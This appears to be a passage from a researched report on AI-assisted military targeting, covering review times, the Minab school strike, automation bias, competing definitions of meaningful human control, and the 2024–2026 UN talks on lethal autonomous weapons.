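One team working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one at a time and without a break, would have 86.4 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have a little over 14 minutes. The pace later slowed. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, which would give one team about four minutes per target and ten teams about 42.

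These averages may differ greatly from the time reviewers spent on any one target. The attackers chose when to start the war, so planners may have vetted many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, leaving reviewers only to confirm that nothing had changed. If that took five minutes for each of 900 targets, ten teams would have had 99 minutes for each of the other 100. But if 400 new targets had come up in the first two hours, the same teams would have had three minutes for each. The averages also leave out targets that reviewers examined and rejected, and they measure the whole team's time, although the lawyer may see a file for only a small part of it.

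Planning has sped up even more, if Sankar's figures from the first section are right. One person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours spends an average of 14.4 seconds on each. The same work used to take 50 people two weeks, or about four person-hours per strike, assuming a 40-hour week.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. But speed can also save lives. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, quotes a general who said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which helped them avoid Iranian threats.

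Evidence on whether AI has made targeting safer for civilians is limited. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that AI caused it, since the campaign may have changed in other ways.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the war, is the most closely examined failure of this process. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) gives 123 deaths; O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children; and Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175.

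Early accounts treated the Minab strike as a targeting error caused by old intelligence. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* takes this view and presents the strike as an example of people blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it.

In September 2026, US press reports added over-reliance on AI to the causes of the US strike on an Iranian primary school. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) relayed details from US officials in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts had noticed the change by 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was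 not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

The two explanations are compatible, since the mistake began with the outdated record and reliance on Maven may have removed a chance to catch it. If staff took the absence of a warning to mean the data was sound, they made an error of omission, the kind that the West Point experiment could not measure. It is unclear whether anyone would have checked the images without Maven. People made similar mistakes long before AI. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this type of error.

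More review time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check a source other than the main database. The database would have shown the same wrong entry after 14 minutes as after 86 seconds, while a recent satellite image might have revealed the error in less than a minute.

CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that the investigation into the strike had been with a military command for months, and that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. The account of over-reliance on AI therefore rests on what officials told reporters.

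### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, blame tends to fall on the person closest to it. If that person was operating an automated system, they can be blamed for a failure over which they had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

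In 2017 the USS *John McCain* collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software (Ding 2024). The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators used to older equipment. Ding's *Machine Failing* also discusses the Patriot shootdowns, and argues that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to such accidents.

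The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, and it did not blame them for the failures of the wider system. It listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the planning of the airspace. Other people had determined most of these before the aircraft appeared on the crew's radar.

The danger in the Minab case is that no one will be held responsible. An officer who approved the strike could say that Maven had raised no warning, and Palantir has already said that finding bad intelligence was not its job. Whoever left the 2019 warning in a disconnected system could just as conveniently blame "the AI". Formal human approval makes it easy to name someone after a strike, but holding that person responsible is fair only if they had the information and time to refuse.

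### Training and design that help

Training works best when it includes the system's failures. The Patriot crew had practised against threats but not false alarms, so they had little experience of the symbol being wrong. Exercises with planted errors would give operators that experience and let commanders measure how many errors operators catch. The West Point results suggest that people can learn to match their trust to how well tested a system is, although nobody has shown which part of the cadets' education taught them to do this.

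Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends keeping designs consistent across upgrades.

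The order of the steps may also matter. Participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user sees a yellow box around the target from the start. A reviewer could first judge the image without the box, at least for a sample of targets. This would take longer, and it would be impractical for a crew that may have only a minute before a missile hits.

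Other improvements don't depend on anyone's willpower at the last moment. Narrower classification criteria would have made the Patriot less likely to mistake the Tornado for a missile. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and making the cockpit warning work for every kind of failure. A targeting database could show when someone last verified each building, and withhold any entry whose verification is too old until an analyst has looked at a recent image. In Minab, where the warning was missing, this would have made a check mandatory.

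Such features have to be in the software before a war starts, and Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for them.

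## What makes human control meaningful

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but almost no independent evidence on which to base a refusal. Since 2013, campaigners, security analysts, lawyers and philosophers have tried to define what people need, besides the power to say no, for a use of force to be under meaningful human control. Three invented cases help to show where their definitions agree and where they differ:

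- An operator approves every strike that a targeting program recommends, without reading the files.
- A commander sends an armed drone to a small, empty patch of sea for 30 minutes, to attack any vessel whose radar matches that of a particular missile boat. The drone has no data link, so nobody can call it back.
- A developer can disable the model that a military is using, but cannot see what anyone asks it or what happens as a result.

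This developer has more power than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which it could not shut down.

### Information, action and accountability

Article 36 made its original demand because British policy seemed to contradict itself. In March 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet according to a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, it would be only "a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and this would be legal if the controlling system properly applied the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called on the government to commit to meaningful human control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

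1. Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting the target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
2. Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
3. Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The demand for meaningful human control rests on a view of what law is. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage, but no formula determines when harm is excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgment. Article 36 argued that the rules get their force from people who are free to break them and choose not to, so better software would not solve the problem. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) also opposes autonomous weapons, even if they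 follow the rules better than people do.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, developed the idea for diplomats meeting in Geneva. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability. They also held that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not count as control. The operator who never reads the files therefore lacks meaningful control, despite taking a positive action before every strike.

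The commander's case is harder. Article 36 held that setting a mission's parameters was "clearly not sufficient", but the commander also orders the launch, and may know enough about that patch of sea to judge the whole mission as a single attack. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can involve several targets, but say a weapon must not move on to a second attack without a new human order. They admit that nobody has settled how far apart the targets can be or how long an attack can last. They also allow another system or process to intervene, so a timer that disarms the drone after 30 minutes might be enough.

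The developer is too far from the attack to exercise meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes place this control at the tactical level, where someone applies the law to a particular attack. In their view, even a general cannot exercise it by directing a whole campaign, and the developer knows far less about each attack than the general does.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

The security analysts Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armed forces already use. They reasoned that if a definition rules out most of these weapons, it cannot identify what is new about autonomy. They were responding partly to Sharkey's group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had said in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the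 attack.

People have never been able to abort a stone once it has left the sling. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire without anyone pressing a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre considered these weapons to be under human control, and looked for what they had in common. They arrived at three components:

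1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have proper training.

To show what the first component excludes, they describe a person who has to press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. The operator in the first case likewise responds to a signal without making an informed decision, even though the files may contain everything a person needs to judge the strikes.

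The commander has meaningful control if they understand how the drone's sensor behaves and have good reason to think the attack is lawful. They can't recall the drone, but knowing in advance what it will do makes up for that. The developer doesn't make decisions about any attack, so it lacks the first two components. It contributes to the third by building and testing the model well, but it could do that without a switch.

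Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful human control is only a means of complying with the law of war or a separate requirement. If it is separate, the commander's attack could be lawful but still unacceptable.

Control also doesn't guarantee that someone will be held accountable for a mistake. Suppose the drone is well tested and the commander well informed, but it still sinks a fishing boat. Crootof (2016) points out in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that nobody would be liable for such an attack under international criminal law unless someone had acted wilfully. She proposes making states pay compensation through a system of "war torts".

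### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, from the philosophy of free will. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can prevent someone from responding to good reasons, and brainwashing can make someone act on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

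The first is tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They test this by asking what would happen if the facts were different, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Take a system that checks whether children are at a target:

- If children were there, the system would detect them.
- If they were not there, the system would not report them.

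The system must also act on the answer. If children would be a reason for the commander to call off the strike, their presence has to change what the system does.

A good test record does not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but someone discovered that it was classifying images by whether they contained snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting model could make the same kind of mistake if most of the missile launchers in its training images stood on sand.

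The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has meaningful control in this case, because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

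According to this theory, the strikes can be under meaningful human control even though the operator contributes nothing, as long as the targeting program reliably responds to the commander's reasons and the commander understands the program and accepts responsibility. But a commander who counts on the operator to catch the program's mistakes has misunderstood the system, and the tracing condition then fails unless someone else meets it.

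Meaningful control over the drone depends heavily on where at sea it is used. A fishing boat with a similar radar would be a reason not to attack, but the drone could not tell the boat from its target. Choosing an empty area makes this problem less likely to arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control on roads that keep cars and cyclists apart. They reject the view that someone must always decide shortly before each attack.

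Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that steps like NATO's existing ones could make autonomous weapons lawful in many situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less confident. They doubt that commanders currently understand these weapons well enough, whatever the official procedures require.

The developer's off switch fails the tracking test. The developer cannot see the target, so the developer would leave the model running whether or not children were there.

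Meeting both conditions does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon against civilians can have meaningful control over it, and that control is part of what makes the commander guilty.

### Control across the planning process

Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed over 50 people with experience of targeting, thinks the debate pays too much attention to whoever fires the weapon. In *Autonomous weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2018), she follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

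Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the release area, where the bomb's computer indicates the best moment for release, and presses the switch. The bomb then guides itself by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound or carries out any legal analysis.

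This pilot does little more than the operator who approves strikes unread, but other people have already examined the pilot's target. Ekelhof therefore asks whether the military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions, which she calls distributed control. On this view, approving strikes unread may be harmless if others have checked every target, but not if the targets come straight from the program. The commander's limits are an ordinary part of planning, and the drone needs no later intervention if the planning was sound.

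Spreading control among many people does not guarantee that any of them will check the right thing, as the Minab strike showed.

In the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, Lena Trabucco extends the argument to weapons developers, asking whether they have meaningful control when they set the boundaries of a system's behaviour. An operator who reads on a display that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may react differently on reading that there is a 5% chance it is not. The designer who chooses the wording could influence thousands of approvals without being able to stop a strike.

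### Why a stop button is not enough

| Account | Operator who approves unread | Commander who cannot intervene | Developer who cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | No control. | Possible, if the mission is narrow enough to be one attack and something else can intervene. | No control over attacks. |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No control. | Control, with enough information, testing and training. | No control over attacks. |
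| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Possible, if the program tracks the right reasons and someone else understands it. | Possible, if the limits keep out situations the drone cannot handle. | The switch does not track what happens at the target. |
| Ekelhof | Possible, if others have checked the targets. | Possible, if the planning was sound. | At most a small part of the organisation's control. |

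The operator can stop any strike and the developer can stop the whole model, but that power alone does not give either of them meaningful control. According to Horowitz and Scharre or Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, such power is not always necessary either, because the commander may have meaningful control without being able to stop a strike after launch.

Others, such as the Red Cross, insist that humans be able to shut the weapon off. Its 2016 statement, which Crootof quotes, includes "the human ability to deactivate it if need be" among its conditions. This ability matters more the longer a weapon operates and the more its surroundings can change. It would add far more to a week-long patrol near a fishing port than to a half-hour mission over empty sea, where it would add little.

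### Whether a developer's switch adds control

A developer's switch can improve control if the developer knows something important that the users do not. Suppose its engineers discover that the model mistakes ambulances parked on sand for missile launchers. They do not need to see any particular strike to know that the model is unsafe for choosing targets. They would be disabling it for a reason that any responsible commander would share.

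A warning from the developer could convey the same information as switching the model off and do less damage, because the commander could stop using the model for targeting but keep using it to manage supplies. The off switch is more useful than a warning only if the warning would arrive too late or the military would ignore it.

In other situations, the switch only adds another controller. If the company disables the model over an unpaid bill, operations stop for a reason unrelated to any target. The commander also loses some control. Roff and Moyes count predictability and reliability as elements of control, and a tool that an outsider can turn off at any time is less predictable and less reliable.

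The theory of tracking does not settle whose reasons should prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to relevant human reasons, but those could belong to a commander, a designer or a legislator. If a company disabled its model to prevent surveillance that the ministry considered lawful, the company and the ministry would disagree about whether disabling it had improved human control, and both could cite the theory in support of their position.

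Adding another controller also makes responsibility harder to assign, a difficulty Trabucco calls the "many hands problem". The commander may assume that the developer would have disabled a defective model, while the developer assumes that the commander is checking the results. After a disaster, people might blame the developer for leaving the model on, although the developer had no way of knowing what was happening.

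A developer that could see and judge every request in time would have more control over individual strikes, but it would also be taking part in targeting and would share responsibility for the strikes it allowed.

### Designing for meaningful control

Since operators can only use the controls that designers give them, several proposals turn the definitions into requirements for design. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* describes the operator as a latecomer, whose influence depends on choices made during development. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

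Roff and Moyes want systems that can show users their goals and reasoning, with displays designed for real users rather than ideal ones in a laboratory. A malfunctioning system should degrade gradually rather than fail catastrophically. The Pentagon's directive, as Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, time limits on operation, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

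Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. They also want designers to consider the system's surroundings and the training and institutions behind it. In the ambulance example, this could mean giving commanders a list of the conditions in which the model makes mistakes, so that those responsible for its use also know its limits.

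Governments could check for these properties before buying a weapon. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) considers using these reviews to test the capacity for meaningful human control.

Such tests will become harder. Armed forces have mostly used autonomous targeting against missiles, aircraft and other plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026) expects its use to spread to more kinds of target and more environments. A test over open sea would then be weak evidence of how the same weapon behaves near a port.

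### The objection that the phrase is too vague

Crootof imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. The first thinks a person must approve each action, the second that a person must be able to veto it, and the third that it is enough for a person to have written the original program. All three could sign the same declaration and then build completely different weapons. At a UN meeting in 2015, several states called the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, a later article by Ekelhof, concludes that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

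People disagree about what humans are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists weapon systems, their critical functions and individual attacks as possible answers. Even if "meaningful human control" is broken into elements, states can still argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training".

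Trabucco doubts that Article 36's three elements add much. She argues that the law of war already requires commanders to gather information, and that waiting for a person to authorise each attack loses the speed that makes autonomy useful. She adds that accountability matters after an attack but does not affect how the weapon behaves. This goes too far, since people who expect to answer for a weapon have a reason to test it more carefully. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook considers the standard useless and potentially harmful unless it is refined further, but still recommends adopting it with a three-factor test.

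Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" only indicates that governments have to decide what kind of control they want. They add that the law already relies on a similar idea, since commanders can be liable for failing to prevent crimes only if they had "effective control" over the subordinates who committed them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) also defends the phrase by pointing to existing legal requirements of control.

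Crootof thinks some vagueness helps. States can agree that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about capital punishment, and work out the details later. The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons is also imprecise, but it still excludes the most extreme weapons. Campaigners argued that it already covered anti-personnel landmines, and the United States replied that self-deactivating mines were not automatically unlawful.

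She does set a limit on how states may interpret the phrase, which is that more human control must not put soldiers and civilians in greater danger. For example, a commander may have to choose between a precision-guided missile and a bomber with a pilot on board. The missile may be harder to call off, but if it is more accurate and puts no pilot at risk, she would not want a rule about human control to forbid it.

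A more precise definition would not end the dispute over the commander's drone. Sharkey's group takes a clear position on whether a person must be able to abort an attack, and Horowitz and Scharre clearly take the opposite one. States that want to keep such weapons therefore have a reason to prefer the vague phrase.

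## What states and campaigners demand for autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been trying since 2014 to turn the idea of human control into rules governments could adopt. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted "elements" of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Red Cross and campaign groups could also speak in the group. It decided by consensus, so a single state could block any sentence.

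Governments in the group argued about what people should still be able to do once a weapon is running, and whether to require this or only recommend it. Few asked for a person to approve every target.

### A definition that turns on capability

The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses the wording.

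According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A warship's air-defence system that can either wait for permission or fire by itself would therefore seem to meet the definition even when set to wait. The definition determines which weapons the other provisions cover and does not itself ban any.

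### Whether anyone must be able to intervene

The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed five measures that states "should" take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks so that people can anticipate and control the effects.
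- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can call back would pass the fourth test if it disarmed itself after 30 minutes.

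In the final session, the chair proposed reordering an older phrase to read "control and human judgment", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026). Pakistan objected that if only the judgment is described as human, a reader could conclude that a machine may do the controlling. Norway was very sceptical of the new order and said that the older phrase was already a major concession. Belgium, which had originally wanted "meaningful human control", also considered the older phrase a compromise. The United Kingdom supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need.

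Ireland then proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore and Finland took this to imply constant human control. Singapore called that impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no human can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort it.

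Norway and Pakistan rejected that reading. Pakistan pointed out that Ireland had plainly stated in its text that it did not imply constant direct control. Norway understood the proposal to mean that whenever the law requires a new judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. Suppose a drone is hunting tanks along a road and refugees begin to use the same road. The commander has a duty to reassess the attack, but can't act on a new decision if the drone cannot receive it.

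The United States regarded a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and steps to limit civilian harm as always necessary. The US delegate said that intervening in a weapon's operation or deactivating it was sometimes not feasible, so he wanted both measures only "to the extent feasible". He also rejected the phrase "in a timely manner", because the law of war sets no general time limits on weapons. Instead, he proposed neutralising or deactivating a weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose, wording adapted from the CCW's rules on mines. For the drone on the road, that would mean after the tanks have gone. If refugees arrived, a separate US proposal would apply, on measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible.

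Pakistan identified what divided the two camps. If giving effect to a judgment only requires personnel to act with care, a diligent commander has done enough, whatever the weapon can do. Pakistan wanted the commander to also be able to act. This is close to the difference between a supplier having the right to halt a system and being able to halt it.

China called human control the core of the provision, but it opposed limits on duration and area and proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". It had given the off switch more weight in a 2018 paper to the group, which listed being impossible to terminate among the defining features of a lethal autonomous weapon. Any weapon with a working off switch would have fallen outside that definition.

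| | Control the party would accept | Stopping the weapon after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Continuous human oversight | Required, in real time |
| Norway and Pakistan | Direct or indirect control, with the capacity to act on a judgment | Required when changed circumstances call for a new judgment |
| Red Cross | Control over the weapon's effects in each attack | Users must be able to deactivate it in time |
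| United States | Human judgment, exercised before or during use | Only as far as feasible |
| China | Human control, but not constant control | Built in during development, as needed |
| Israel | Measures before use can be enough | One optional tool among several |

Russia has opposed the project as a whole rather than particular clauses. It holds that existing law governs autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to keep control over its own. India has also called a treaty premature and prefers to keep the subject within the CCW. On deactivation, the US delegate credited India with pointing out that there are various ways to abort an autonomous weapon's mission.

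### The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new treaty law, but its position would still allow many existing weapons. Its delegate told the group that the law of war requires people to control the effects of an attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. To ensure control over effects, the ICRC would ban the systems that are hardest to control and restrict the rest.

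The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two rules that the group's draft lacked, one of them a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or designed to target them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

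The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, then lose that status by returning to ordinary service before the weapon arrives. A tank is very unlikely to change status like this. The rule would remove much of the need to intervene late, because fewer of the facts behind the original decision could change.

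Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objects to autonomous weapons on broader moral grounds. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called on states to "reject the automation of killing" and to combine prohibitions with positive duties to keep meaningful human control. Like the ICRC, it demands a ban on systems that target people, and neither organisation would accept a veto or an off switch as a substitute for that ban.

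### The US standard

US Directive 3000.09 sets a loose general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its rules about stopping are more specific. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The Pentagon's principles for AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

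A weapon with no radio link could satisfy the directive's rule on time and area by stopping itself when its time limit expires. The directive therefore does not require that a person be able to call off every attack.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. These officials can veto a type of weapon but have no role in individual strikes. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, including those that protect bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people.

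These rules may not last. The June memorandum that ordered an update was part of a push to speed up military use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Its 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and the government had still not published a new version by late September, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The rules that a Senate panel approved in 2026 would go further than the 2023 directive by writing human supervision and a means of intervention into law, which a secretary of war could not rewrite alone.

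### How the talks ended

On the last day of the September session, the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed from the group's report, according to a Washington Post account that Tan relays. The account is based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The changes were made in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and no civil society observers present. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

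According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the deletions included references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report kept its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Tan lists the deactivation measure among the deletions, but neither claims to list them all.

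IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the loss of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The December draft had asked only that a human assess the legal obligations, especially as they related to the effects of the weapon's targeting functions. A commander could do that before launch for a whole mission, without approving each target. Tan reports that several of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions in the Pentagon's own directive. The US delegation was apparently unwilling to accept internationally what its government already required at home, perhaps because a government can revise its own directive whenever it likes.

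Support for a treaty was growing nonetheless. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. Midway through the Seventh Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the 98 as supporting or open to negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

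The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, in which Russia held up the proceedings, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last night:

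1. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol".
2. The presumption disappeared.
3. At about two in the morning, the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase had gone.

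The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the new mandate goes further than the previous one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument, but Russia or the United States can still refuse a binding text in 2028, as they did in 2026.

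No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have backed resolutions on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted its first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among the opponents, and a second in December 2024 by 166 to 3. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) explains why Russia opposed the second resolution in committee, where it also voted against ten individual paragraphs. The United States supported both resolutions but joined Russia in voting against a third in November 2025, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved by 156 votes to 5.

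These resolutions do not bind states, but they have led to a report by the Secretary-General and consultations in New York, which could become an alternative to Geneva. After the Review Conference, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. States have done this before. In 1997, those unhappy with the CCW's mine rules negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. They would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too, and it would then bind mainly the states that already agree with it. Supporters can answer that a treaty may still make a weapon harder for outsiders to export or to use alongside allies.

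### The arguments over requiring human control

Many supporters of a treaty start from the argument that applying the law requires human judgement. Sri Lanka's delegate argued that weighing proportionality, telling fighters from civilians and recognising surrender require human reasoning that machines cannot perform. Israel replied that the law requires a lawful result but does not prescribe how to reach it. On this view, human control is one possible way to comply, and a sound design with sensible limits could also be enough.

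Israel's reply is strongest where people can settle the legal questions in advance, as with a system that shoots only at incoming missiles, and weaker for a weapon that searches a town for hours. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care towards civilians, which can require a fresh assessment as the situation changes. Better software might one day make that assessment accurately. A supporter of human control whose objection rests only on accuracy would then have to give it up.

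Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life, so letting one decide whom to kill treats the victim as an object. This argument from dignity applies however accurate the weapon is. Critics answer that an artillery crew shelling a grid square does not consider its victims as individuals either, and that a victim may care more about surviving than about who made the decision. A defender can reply that the gunner could at least have refused to fire. The argument applies mainly to weapons aimed at people and gives little reason to object to one that intercepts an uncrewed drone.

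Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Sri Lanka added that war crimes depend on a person's intent and knowledge, which are hard to establish when an algorithm fails. The expert group's draft said that responsibility stays with states and individuals because nobody can transfer it to a machine. This deals with a commander who blames the weapon, but not with a case in which everyone acted carefully and civilians still died. In such a case, requiring an operator might only add a person to blame, like the operators in the moral crumple zone. Compensation from the state, as Crootof proposed, would reach the victims without anyone having to prove a crime.

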